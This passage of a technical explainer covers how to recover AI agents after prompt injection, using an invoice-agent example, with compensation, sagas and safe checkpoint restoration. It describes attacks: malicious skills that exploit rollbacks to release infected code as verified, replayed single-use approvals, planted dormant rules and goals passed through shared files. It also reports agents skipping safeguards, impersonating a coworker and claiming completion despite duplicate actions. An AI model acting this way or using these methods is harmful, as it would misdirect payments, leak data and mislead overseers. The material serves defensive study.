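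The researchers tested the voters on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. When the agent used a 2024 model, attacks succeeded in 48.2% of cases without voters and in 1.4% with a rule-based voter and a model that could overrule it. With both in place, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 81.4% to 78.4%. But the researchers had derived the rules from the same 2024 model's runs on the benchmark, so unfamiliar attacks would probably succeed more often.

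In a third test, six agents added type annotations to a large program. When a supervising agent read all their logs and sent them useful information, they completed 17% more files with 41% fewer tokens. The supervisor could also spread a false account number to all six, so the operator should freeze the supervisor along with them.

LogAct doesn't yet solve joint recovery. Its guarantees assume that only one agent acts on the environment, and the researchers leave coordinating several agents to future work. They also say that recovery guided by a model can't guarantee a clean state. Finding a consistent cut still requires matching the agents' separate logs. If all agents wrote every event to one log, any earlier point in that log would be a consistent cut, because each message would be logged as sent before it was logged as received. Nakajima's ActiveGraph, which rebuilds a run from a single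 event log, could in principle work this way.

### Unrecorded channels and shared undo

All these methods can follow only recorded channels. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 study of agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. The agents could store these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. If the records agent had picked up the false details from a shared spreadsheet, the message log would not show the transfer, and the cut at steps 40 and 55 might look clean when it wasn't. The harness should therefore log reads and writes of shared files as it logs messages. If it can't monitor a file, the operator has to assume that every agent with access has read it.

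Shared files can also make a rollback destroy other agents' work. *ACRFence*, which lists problems reported by users of twelve agent frameworks, cites a 2025 forum thread reporting that undoing one agent's changes in version 2.0 of the coding tool Cursor also reverted those of unrelated agents. The thread doesn't show how common this was, but any checkpoint that covers a whole shared folder carries the same risk. If the invoice and records agents used one folder, returning it to step 40 would erase the records agent's legitimate changes from the following 60 steps. Giving each agent its own folder and merging the changes later avoids this. If agents must share a folder, the harness should record which agent made each change, so that the operator can reverse one agent's changes and check whether later work depends on them.

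## Repairing effects outside the agent that a rollback leaves in place

After the operator restores both agents to a clean and consistent cut, the attacker still has the money, because the bank carried out the payment from step 83 and the agents' checkpoints don't include the bank's accounts.

### The output commit problem

A rollback can't undo some outputs, such as a printed character or cash dispensed by a machine, to use Elnozahy and colleagues' examples. Before releasing an output, a system therefore has to make sure it won't have to be undone. Engineers call this the output commit problem. For crashes, storing the log before each output is enough, because the harness can then rebuild the state that produced it.

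This doesn't help after an attack. The harness could have rebuilt the state at step 83 perfectly, but the account number in it was false, so it would have had to hold the payment until someone had checked the number. A fixed delay would not have been enough. If the harness had held every payment for 20 steps, the false one would still have been waiting at step 100, but the alarm in the example was triggered by a completed payment, so it would not have gone off.

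Delays also make legitimate payments late, and some tasks can't be delayed. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that a negotiating agent can't learn how the other side will react without sending an offer. If an output can't wait, its owner needs a way to make up for any harm it causes.

### Four kinds of external effect

The possible amends depend on the effect:

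| Kind of effect | Example | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible by the same service | The agent changes a supplier's address in an online accounting program | Write the old address back | Nothing, if nobody used the wrong address |
| Offset by a compensation | The agent overpays a supplier | The supplier refunds the difference | Two entries on the bank statement, perhaps a fee |
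| Correctable only by notice | The agent tells a supplier that money is on its way | Send a correction | Whatever the supplier did before reading it |
| Irreversible | The agent sends a confidential contract or a password to an outsider | None, though the owner can limit further harm | The outsider's knowledge |

A single run can leave several kinds of effects that need different repairs. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, a question over the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. The account name can be changed back in the chat service, but the message can only be corrected by sending a second one. Restoring the agent's own state would neither change the name back nor correct the message.

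*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent making the repair must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The payment at step 83 fails the last two conditions because the company can't take money out of the attacker's account and the attacker has already received the payment.

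The payment therefore belongs to the second kind at best. The company can ask its bank to recall the money, which may work if the attacker hasn't moved it yet. Gray (1981), an early account of database transactions, also counts legal redress as compensation. If the attacker has emptied the account and nobody can find them, the loss is irreversible in practice. The operator should call the bank as soon as the alarm goes off, before tracing the root or choosing a checkpoint. The real supplier's invoice is still unpaid, whether or not the money comes back.

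Suppose the attacker's document had also requested a copy of a confidential contract, and the agent had emailed it. The attacker could still know what the contract said after the message was deleted from the server. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, the highest of their five classes, even if the service can delete the message. If the contract contained a password, the company can replace it so that the stolen one no longer works, but it can't do the same for the prices in the contract.

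Actions can be hard to classify. In draft ratings of 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi placed 203 above the lowest class, including 115 in the highest. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. An operator has to settle both points for their own setup.

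### Sagas

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to prepare amends in advance. A saga is a sequence of steps T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If a step fails after the first j have finished, the system compensates for those in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes the same method for business processes that involve several services. Suppose the invoice agent orders goods from a supplier that wants payment in advance:

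| Step | Action | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve 5,000 euros in the department's budget | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Pay the supplier | Claim a refund |
| 3 | Book a courier to collect the goods | Cancel the booking |

If the courier has no free van, the harness claims the refund and then releases the budget. If it released the budget first, the department could spend the 5,000 euros on something else before the refund arrived.

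A compensating step often differs from an exact undo, because other actions may have taken place in the meantime. Suppose the company had 12,000 euros in its account before the false payment of 5,000, and the agent then paid a legitimate supplier 2,000. The balance is now 5,000. Resetting it to 12,000 would wrongly cancel the legitimate payment too, while a refund of 5,000 gives the correct balance of 10,000. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* warns against simply restoring the original state for this reason. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) treats plain undo as one extreme of compensation and application-specific repairs as the other.

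Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the agent's saved copy of the file erased the other person's work. A program that merged the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the original state would not have revealed the loss.

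A refund also doesn't reverse what other people did because of the payment. Trofimov and Novikov call this "phantom compensation" and give the example of a supplier that acts on an offer before the buyer withdraws it. In the invoice example, the agent postponed a supplier's invoice because the balance was low. That supplier may have charged a late fee or stopped a delivery, which the operator has to settle separately.

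Compensating for something that never happened can also be a mistake. If the log contains the payment request but no answer from the bank, the payment may or may not have gone through. Trofimov and Novikov warn against issuing a refund in this situation unless the refund tool itself first checks that the payment occurred. The operator should first ask the bank whether the payment went through.

A saga starts compensation only when a step fails, so it wouldn't have started any in the invoice example, where the false payment and the steps after it succeeded. The operator would have to start compensation at step 100, when the deadlines for some remedies might have passed. It therefore helps to record with each action the deadline for compensating it. Only actions that depend on each other need to be compensated in reverse order, so the operator can handle the others in order of urgency.

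### Three agent systems

Three systems from 2026 delay an agent's tool calls or compensate for their effects. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) records how to undo each change to an outside service. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) combines compensation with delays for actions that can't be undone. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) delays all external actions until the whole task has passed a check.

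| System | What it delays | What it compensates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian | Nothing, but it refuses calls that it can't compensate | Database changes, in the tested version | Nobody else changes the same data |
| Atomix | E-mails, transfers and other irreversible actions; some local changes | Actions that the service can cancel or refund, such as bookings | Someone has described each tool correctly, and cancellations work |
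| Cordon | All external actions | Nothing automatically, but it keeps the records that a person would need | Tools declare what they read, change and send, and their actions can wait |

Planarian places a relay between the agent and the outside service. Before each database change, the relay copies the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows are new. These steps and the change itself share a single database transaction, so the change can't take effect without the information needed to undo it. During a rollback, Planarian undoes the database changes in reverse order and restores the agent's files and programs. In 50 database tasks, with a rollback and a checkpoint after every request, this added 3% to the running time.

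The test measured speed, and the recorded runs contained no changes by other users. If the invoice agent and the company's bookkeepers edited the same supplier table, Planarian could restore the right account number but erase a bookkeeper's later correction in the same row. Planarian would also refuse the agent's payments unless someone wrote a compensating action for them. A recall request would be a poor choice because the bank may not be able to get the money back.

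Atomix handles each action according to whether the service can reverse it and whether the action can wait. In a travel example, Atomix books the hotel at once because it can cancel the booking later. It holds back the confirmation e-mail and reports it to the agent as queued. Atomix sends the e-mail once the whole group of actions is complete and no earlier work on the same bookings is still in progress. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the e-mail.

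Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 e-mails that should not have been sent, for example because another tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated data. Atomix sent none of them, a saga sent 400, and a method that reran the agent from a checkpoint sent 200. Two other methods that hold back e-mails also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. All the methods delivered 500 valid e-mails correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the e-mails, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid ones, so its protection depends heavily on correct descriptions.

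Atomix also can't release several irreversible actions at the same moment. If a payment goes through but the accompanying message fails repeatedly, Atomix stops and records which action succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov explain that no software above the tools can avoid this limitation. The services would have to support a joint commit, in which each one first guarantees that it can carry out its part.

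None of the 500 cases involved an attack. A payment to the wrong account doesn't cause an error, so Atomix would release it like any other. However, an operator can add a check that Atomix runs just before release. For the invoice agent, this check could compare the account number with one the supplier confirmed by phone.

Cordon includes checks of this kind and tracks which earlier results each waiting action came from. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log file that contains an access key, summarises the file and prepares a message to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself. Cordon traces the message back to the key and can block it even if the summary no longer contains the key word for word. Cordon also makes local changes in a separate copy of the workspace and discards them if the task fails the check.

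The researchers wrote 45 tasks that led to harmful effects, such as sending out secrets, changing sensitive files or deleting many files at once. An ordinary agent caused the effect in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it, including the wait for a user who approved every request. On two benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

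Cordon would therefore have been a good defence against sending out the confidential contract. It would probably have missed the false payment, because it checks one task at a time, and the invoice agent read the attacker's document in one task and paid the invoice in a later one. Unless the supplier note was labelled with its source, the payment would appear to be based on the agent's own memory.

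All three systems need someone to describe the tools, because the tools' own descriptions contain too little information. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. MCP lets a provider label a tool with four yes-or-no hints, such as whether it only reads data, but none of them covers how to compensate for an action or how to check whether it went through. About a quarter of the tools had no hints.

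### Whom to notify and what to revoke

Even if the operator can't undo an effect, the event log helps them limit the damage. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the stored records that justified it. Once an investigator finds a false record, these links give a limited list of effects to deal with. The invoice agent's list could look like this, with the contract included as a hypothetical addition:

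| In the log | Whom to notify | What to revoke or correct |
|---|---|---|
| The payment at step 83, with the bank's reference number | The company's bank | Request a recall and block the attacker's account as a payee |
| The message at step 85 that the money was on its way | The real supplier | Correct the message and agree on a new payment date |
| The invoice postponed at step 92 | The other supplier | Pay the invoice and settle any late fee |
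| The keys and approvals available to the agent from step 47 onward | The services that issued them | Replace the keys and cancel unused approvals |
| The contract sent to the attacker | The supplier named in it, and the company's lawyers | Replace any passwords it contains |

To repair the effects of an e-mail, the operator needs to know who received it and what was attached, so a log entry that only records "e-mail sent" isn't enough. Cordon records the destination and content of each external action, the earlier results that led to it, and whether the action went out. When the recorder removes keys from the log, it should leave their names so the operator knows which ones to replace.

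The operator should record the progress of each repair, because compensations can fail. Atomix, for example, marks an effect as unresolved and reports it to the operator if the compensation fails or leaves part of the effect in place. A refund claim should stay open until the company receives the money or writes it off.

### Who should plan the repair

Asking the agent to repair the damage can go wrong even without an attacker, although the agent has the tools and the history. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) reports that recovery planned by a model can take a lot of time and many tokens, and can compensate for actions that needed no repair. RAC instead uses a fixed procedure outside the agent that takes the compensations from a log. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, warns that weaker agents can go further off course when they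 try to recover.

A compromised agent can turn the repair into a second attack. If the operator tells the invoice agent that the payment at step 83 was a mistake, the agent may look up the supplier's contact details in the attacker's document and ask the attacker for a refund. The attacker could reply that the first payment failed and request another. An agent with a refund tool can also send out money labelled as a repair.

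Planarian lets the agent call the rollback function itself. This helps an agent undo its own mistakes, but a compromised agent could use it to undo legitimate database changes. A rollback also leaves the agent's context unchanged, so that the agent has a record of what it tried. After a prompt injection, the attacker's instructions would still be in the context after a rollback. The operator should disable the agent's access to the rollback function during an investigation and clean the context separately.

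It is safer to have an ordinary program draw up the list from the log and a person approve each payment, refund and message. The person should take phone numbers and addresses from records made before step 47 and use credentials the agent has never had. Before the agent resumes, the harness also has to add the completed payments and repairs to the agent's restored records so that it doesn't repeat them.

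## New security failures that restoring can cause

The harness can load checkpoint 40 without any error and still leave the invoice agent in a state that no honest run could reach. The agent's conversation would come from step 40 and the bank's records from step 100, and an approval that the agent has already used might look unused again. The thesis of *Safe to Resume?* (Wu and colleagues, August 2026) is that a faithful restore is not necessarily a secure one. An attacker needs storage access to put back an old memory file, but can trigger these failures just by causing an ordinary error at a convenient moment, for example through a tool they control. The operator or the harness will then restore the agent as usual.

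After a restore, the agent's decisions, permissions and assumptions must still fit together as they could have in some run without a rollback. The researchers call this property execution continuity. It can fail immediately, because the restored parts never belonged together, or later, when the agent takes a step that an uninterrupted run would not have allowed, such as paying twice on one approval.

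### Five ways a correct restore can fail

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's own state, which then stays newer or falls back to something older | The conversation returns to step 40, but the separate memory store still contains the note from step 52 |
| Mutually inconsistent state | The restored parts come from moments that don't fit together | The conversation records that the agent corrected a supplier file, but the file itself is the uncorrected version |
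| Changed outside world | A saved judgement depends on something that has changed since | The agent sends payment reports to a bookkeeper who has left the company |
| Different outcome on re-execution | The agent repeats a step with a new result but keeps an approval that belonged to the old one | A manager approved one payment plan, and the restored agent draws up another and carries it out |
| Forgotten external effect | The restore erases the record of an action whose effect remains | The agent pays an invoice at step 61, returns to step 40 and pays it again |

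Re-execution can also give an attacker several tries. Suppose an agent tests a random sample of a program's functions before releasing it, and the sample exposes a fault. Someone who can trigger a restore may get a second sample that misses the fault. Forgetting an action can do harm even if the agent never repeats it. If an agent creates an access key and a restore erases its record of the key, the key stays active and nobody knows to revoke it.

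The researchers turned three of the five failures into complete attacks. In one, they asked Hermes to remove malicious code from a software project, check the result and prepare a release. The agent used a skill that an attacker had written. Hermes saved a checkpoint of the files just before the clean-up, so the checkpoint contained the malicious code. The agent then removed the code, and the project passed the security check. Next, the skill steered the agent into a failure, and the user rolled the files back. The rollback restored the infected version but left the agent's record of the passed check, so the agent released the infected project as verified, without the attacker having forged the checkpoint or the check result.

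In another attack, the user restored only the task history in Cline. The restored history contained a pending instruction to forward mail from a test mailbox. The mail service had meanwhile switched to the user's real mailbox, so the forwarding rule took effect there.

### How often the failures occurred

To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks in each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, where agents work with an operating system, a database or a simulated household. Programs built on language models recorded each run and traced which steps depended on which parts of the state. The programs then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run and tested whether the suspected failures occurred. The table shows the percentage of runs with each failure.

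| Failure | All runs | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 67.2 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 73.2 | 81.8 | 0 |
| Mutually inconsistent state | 28.2 | 0 | 0 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Changed outside world | 11.4 | 28.5 | 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 15.9 |
| Different outcome on re-execution | 67.7 | 65.7 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 79.3 | 50.4 |
| Forgotten external effect | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

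The type of failure depended on the kind of checkpoint. With LangGraph and CrewAI, the restored records agreed with each other but didn't include the agent's files. With Hermes and Cline, the restored files and conversation often came from different moments. E2B's copy of the whole sandbox avoided both problems, but the model's decisions can still differ the second time, and they did in half of E2B's runs.

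Forgotten external effects were rare because few of the tasks had external effects. Most tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, where actions have no lasting effect outside the system. The invoice agent routinely makes payments and sends messages, so the 2.3% figure is almost no use for estimating its risk.

The researchers counted an item as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so many of the failures in the table may be ordinary errors that an attacker couldn't use. They turned a sample of 30 into attacks, and all 30 worked, but each assumed that the agent was using a skill from the attacker. The figures also depend on when each system saves, so the table is not a ranking of the five systems. CrewAI, for example, showed no failures from a changed outside world because its checkpoints came before the agent had relied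 on anything outside.

### Acting first or recording first

A harness can't fully prevent forgotten effects by saving a checkpoint right next to each external action, because a crash can still happen between the two. If the invoice agent pays first and records the payment afterwards, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment, and the restored agent pays again. If it records the payment first, the crash leaves a record of a payment that never happened, and the supplier gets nothing.

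Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting before recording and recording before acting, in 96 small workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources such as accounts). Each time, they caused a crash between the two operations and let the system recover. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93. Because the crashes were deliberate, these numbers don't measure how often such crashes happen.

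The harness can do better by recording each action it intends to take before it acts, and the result afterwards. If it finds an intended action without a result after a crash, it treats the outcome as unknown and checks with the outside service whether the action happened. *Agent libOS* (2026) proposes a runtime for agents that never treats a timeout or a crash as evidence that an action didn't happen.

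Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these precautions. The full version of the test system recorded each intended action, gave it a fixed identifier and, after a crash, queried the target service to check whether the action had taken effect. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated effects in 117. Without the query, the system still repeated nothing, but all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash stayed unresolved. An invoice agent in that position would not pay twice, but a person would have to find out which invoices it had paid.

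The precautions cut the system's throughput to about one-seventh that of the simplest version. The system also kept each action open until evidence was stored, so 75 of 100 trials stayed open when the evidence couldn't be written.

Asking a service whether a request went through can mislead the agent if the request is still in transit. Suppose a payment request times out, and the agent asks the bank, finds no payment and sends another request. If the first request then arrives, the agent pays twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't rule this out unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. The proof compares a case where the first request is lost with one where it is only late. Every check gives the same answer in both cases until the late request arrives. The agent must eventually resend a lost payment request to finish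 the task, so it will also resend one that is only late.

In Li's tests, leading models that had been told to act exactly once duplicated only 0.5% of requests whose confirmation got lost, because they checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. The remedy is an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request. When Li let every service accept one and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

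Neither the agent's report nor its final output reliably reveals a duplicate. Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated something. In a test described in *Nexus* (2026), an agent's program crashed just after an outside service had completed the third of six stages. All 24 runs ended with the correct output, but the service recorded 174 effects, when 24 runs of six stages need only 144.

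### When the model rewrites its request

An identifier prevents a double payment only if the second request carries the same one, and a model that rewrites its request after a restore may change the identifier. *ACRFence*, from March 2026, describes a test in which an agent transferred money through a simulated bank that rejected reused reference numbers. The agent made up a reference number for each transfer. After the transfer, a service controlled by the payee returned a faulty response that crashed the agent, and the system restored it to the checkpoint before the payment. The model then wrote the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank accepted it.

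This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment used only one scenario and one model of moderate size, Qwen3-32B. But the weakness doesn't depend on the model's skill, because a reference the model generates at random will differ each time unless the harness stores it. An auditor would have trouble noticing the problem, since each payment looks legitimate by itself.

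Agents make similar mistakes when they recover without a restore. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld in which an agent's code failed after making some of its changes, and the agent rewrote it and continued. They estimated that about 25% of these recoveries left lasting harm. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in their sample, 20 repeated an action, four deleted data and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which identifiers can't prevent. The models were mostly older or small, so current ones may do better.

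The same study compared two sources of identifiers for detecting repeated actions. In a pilot with 17 cases, a small model labelled its own actions, and a repeated label returned the old result. This did not measurably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same action a new label when it rewrote the code. Computing the identifier from the content of the request would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have treated necessary changes as repeats in 30 cases, for example when the agent had to put a product back in a cart it had emptied.

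*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a computed identifier of this kind, made from the agent's name, the action's type and content, and a time slot. It suits a quick retry of an identical request, but a restore the next day would probably fall in a different time slot and produce a new identifier.

It is safer for the harness to assign the identifier when it first records the intention, and to keep it outside the checkpoint. The invoice agent's harness could build the identifier from the supplier's name and the invoice number, because the company should pay each invoice once. But the false payment at step 83 used the identifier of a genuine invoice. If the harness sent the corrected payment with the same identifier, the bank would return the old confirmation or reject the request, and the real supplier would remain unpaid. The operator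 therefore has to issue a new identifier for each payment they decide to make again.

*ACRFence* proposes a rule that makes this decision explicit. A relay between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as a logged action and differs only in details such as the reference number, the relay would return the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the request differs in substance, such as in the recipient, the relay would block it until someone declares a new branch of the run.

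This would work well for the invoice agent. The legitimate payments made after step 40 would get their recorded answers, and the corrected payment to the real supplier would need a new branch. After an attack, the operator should declare the branch, because a compromised agent could declare one for another false payment. The researchers had tested only the attacks and had not yet built the defence. They also warn that the model that does the comparing could misjudge a request or be deceived.

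### Approvals that become usable again

A restore can also make a used single-use approval valid again. *ACRFence* describes an employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data. A manager approves, and the agent uses the approval. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The restored agent has the approval but no record of using it, so it deletes a different customer's data when the employee asks.

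Whether an approval can be reused depends on the server. Some servers check only the approval's signature, which proves that someone issued it but not that it is still unused. Both attempts to reuse an approval on such a server succeeded, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. That list must survive a restore. *ACRFence* cites a reported fault in Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which restoring a snapshot brought back a single-use token that nobody could revoke.

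If an agent crashes while using an approval, it can also be unclear whether the approved action happened. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, keeps such an approval marked as used until the target service confirms that nothing happened. Its developers have not finished the procedure for complete crash recovery. Ding and colleagues conclude more generally from such cases that a rollback must never leave an agent with more authority than it had before.

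*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, August 2026), which shares its first author with *ACRFence*, presents a program that checks whether a restore is safe before it happens. Its example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to one supplier, then returns to the checkpoint to look at another supplier. If the harness had only the restored files to work from, it might request a second approval or pay the second supplier as well.

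The checker instead works from a record that the agent can't change. It lists every way the task could still finish under the school's rules and removes those that would make a required result impossible. It permits exactly the ways that remain, or, if there are none, rejects the restore and returns a proof that no safe way exists. When the restored agent reaches the approval step again, it gets the existing approval instead of a new one.

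Zheng and colleagues also prove that a list of all calls and approvals is not enough for this decision. The record must also show which calls refer to the same action. Without that link, the checker can't distinguish a repeated "approve the purchase" from a new request, even by comparing the wording.

The source code is public, and the core of the method has a computer-verified proof. The checker needs a description of the possible steps and the rules in advance, and every tool call has to pass through it. The invoice agent might meet these conditions, since it follows much the same procedure for each invoice. An agent that plans each task itself would be harder to describe.

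### The same problem in virtual machines

Restoring virtual machines caused a related failure long before language models existed. A virtual machine's snapshot includes the state of its random-number generator, so restarting twice from the same snapshot can produce the same "random" numbers. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) showed that this breaks encryption.

Researchers started the browser Firefox in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, then reset the machine to that snapshot twice and visited a different secure website after each reset. Firefox sent both sites the same secret, from which a browser and a site derive the keys for their connection. The owner of one site could therefore have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. Moving the mouse far enough before each visit prevented this, because Firefox drew new randomness from the movements. Security experts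 had recommended browsing in a virtual machine and resetting it to remove malware.

Restoring a web server from a snapshot could do even more damage by exposing the server's secret key. With DSA, a common method of signing at the time, each signature depends on that key and a fresh random number. If a server restarts from a snapshot and signs two messages with the same random number, an observer has two equations with two unknowns and can calculate the key. Ristenpart and Yilek obtained a server's key this way. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) later found cases in which the operating system's random number generator repeated its output after every restart from a snapshot.

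Agents face this risk when a service starts several sandboxes from one copy of a machine. After each restore, the operator must keep a payment's random reference number the same so that the bank can recognise a repeated payment, but must generate new random values for encryption and login tokens.

### Protections lost while working around a failure

A restored agent is likely to run into errors because the operator has replaced its credentials and may have disconnected some of its tools. It may then finish the task in a way that skips a safeguard. In November 2026, Ma, Li and colleagues studied this in *The Detour Is the Danger*, using seven models and twelve tasks. Each task required a protective step, such as scanning a report before uploading it or backing up a file before changing it.

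When the researchers made the protective service fail, the agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When failures occurred at random points, it did so in 9 of 247. It still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. Similarly, if the invoice agent had to phone suppliers about new accounts and its phone service failed, it might go ahead without calling.

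Agents also lost protections in 84 of 251 runs without any fault. Results varied greatly by model. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in its 36 runs with a failing service, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped the safeguards from the start in 25 of 36. In another part of the study, agents continued without protection in 68 runs even after a tool correctly reported that the required check had not succeeded.

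Ma and colleagues built ARGUS, a defence that keeps the conditions for each sensitive action outside the agent and checks them immediately before the action. It ties each piece of evidence to the exact item it concerns, so a passed scan no longer counts once the file has changed. This would also have stopped the malware release, because the check that passed was for the cleaned files. The researchers saw no lost protection in 576 runs with ARGUS, compared with 97 cases in the unprotected runs. Blocking alone left some tasks unfinished. When ARGUS also showed the agent which safe alternatives it had, DeepSeek Flash completed all its tasks with protection, up from 78%.

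Permissions can also change between planning and acting. In scripted tests that included payments, a version of ARGUS that relied on permissions from the start of the session allowed all 112 actions with outdated permissions, while a version that rechecked permissions before each action rejected them all. These results hold only if every sensitive tool goes through the check.

### What a safe restore requires

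The operator can meet most of the requirements now, but has to put the parts together.

| Requirement | What is available now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable request identifiers | Some payment services accept them, and the harness can store them outside the checkpoint | Support from other services, such as most e-mail systems |
| A log of effects outside the checkpoint | An ordinary database that the agent can't change | Built-in support; none of the twelve frameworks that *ACRFence* surveyed guaranteed that an action happens only once |
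| Fresh credentials and random values | The operator can revoke old keys and issue new ones | A remedy for approvals that a server checks only by their signature |
| Renewed checks and approvals | The operator can treat every stored verdict as expired and repeat the check | Automatic renewal outside research systems such as ARGUS |

Renewing an approval requires checking that it still applies, as well as that it is genuine. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires the system to ask the outside services for their current state after every restart and compare it with the conditions under which someone gave the approval. For the invoice agent, an approval to pay 5,000 euros should lapse if the supplier's account, the amount or the approving manager's authority has changed.

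The harness can make this comparison easier by storing exact values. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their recorded runs whose meaning depended on the situation, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a restore, "pay the current account" can refer to a different account without anyone noticing. Storing the account number and date in the plan prevents this.

The agent also has to receive an accurate log of effects. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after a database change. They varied whether the change was actually present and whether the agent's history reported it as successful. When the change was missing, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a true report of success raised the share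 from 38% to 49%.

In a second experiment, the agent had entered a wrong value. Rewriting its history to show the right one lowered its later accuracy from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without information. The invoice agent's operator can't leave the attacker's document in the context, but should tell the agent that the payment at step 83 went to the wrong account, whether the bank has returned the money, and that the real supplier's invoice is still open.

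## Compromise that the log does not show

So far, the operator has always had a recorded item to start from, such as the document from step 47 or the payment from step 83. The proof that selective recovery works also assumes that all influence passes through recorded items, that the record of their origins is complete, that the operator has named every root, and that a repeated step gives the same result. An attack can break any of these assumptions without causing an error in the log. Damage can also be in the model's weights, which the log doesn't cover.

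### When a premise fails

An attacker's influence can persist through a channel that the log does not cover. When the invoice agent paid the attacker at step 83, the bank may have saved the account as a payee under the supplier's name. The harness logs the agent's requests to the bank, but not what the bank stores. If nobody deletes the saved payee, the recovered agent can look up the supplier at the bank, receive the attacker's account number and write it into a new note. Uyar excludes such cases from the proof, along with chat buffers that a framework manages itself. A guarantee based on time still holds, because nothing the agent stored before step 47 can depend on the document. Checkpoint 40 is therefore free of the document's influence. The operator can trust that memory when it is restored, but cannot assume that what the agent adds later is safe.

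Summarizing can erase the record of where a summary came from. Suppose that at step 60 the harness had merged twenty supplier notes into one overview and deleted the notes along with their lists of parents. A search forward from the document would no longer reach the overview. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence if the memory search ranks it higher, so the overview might even override a corrected note. Items whose full ancestry is on record are still guaranteed clean. The operator can extend that guarantee to the rest by treating every item of unknown origin from step 47 onward as a descendant of the document. The agent would then have to rebuild the overview from the original supplier documents.

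The operator may also miss a second root. Suppose the attacker had written at step 12 that the supplier would soon change banks and that it had already arranged this with the accounts department. The agent then noted that a new account from this supplier needed no phone call. If the operator names only the document from step 47, the recovery removes the false bank details but keeps this note, so the next letter with false details will succeed. Rolling back to checkpoint 20 or 40 doesn't help, because both contain the note. The recovered memory is still independent of the document from step 47, but the proof covers only the roots the operator names, so it doesn't rule out influence from the message at step 12.

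*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes attacks with this structure. One message plants a dormant rule and a later one activates it, so each looks less suspicious. An operator who has found a root should therefore also ask why the agent believed it. Here, asking why the agent didn't phone the supplier would lead back to step 12.

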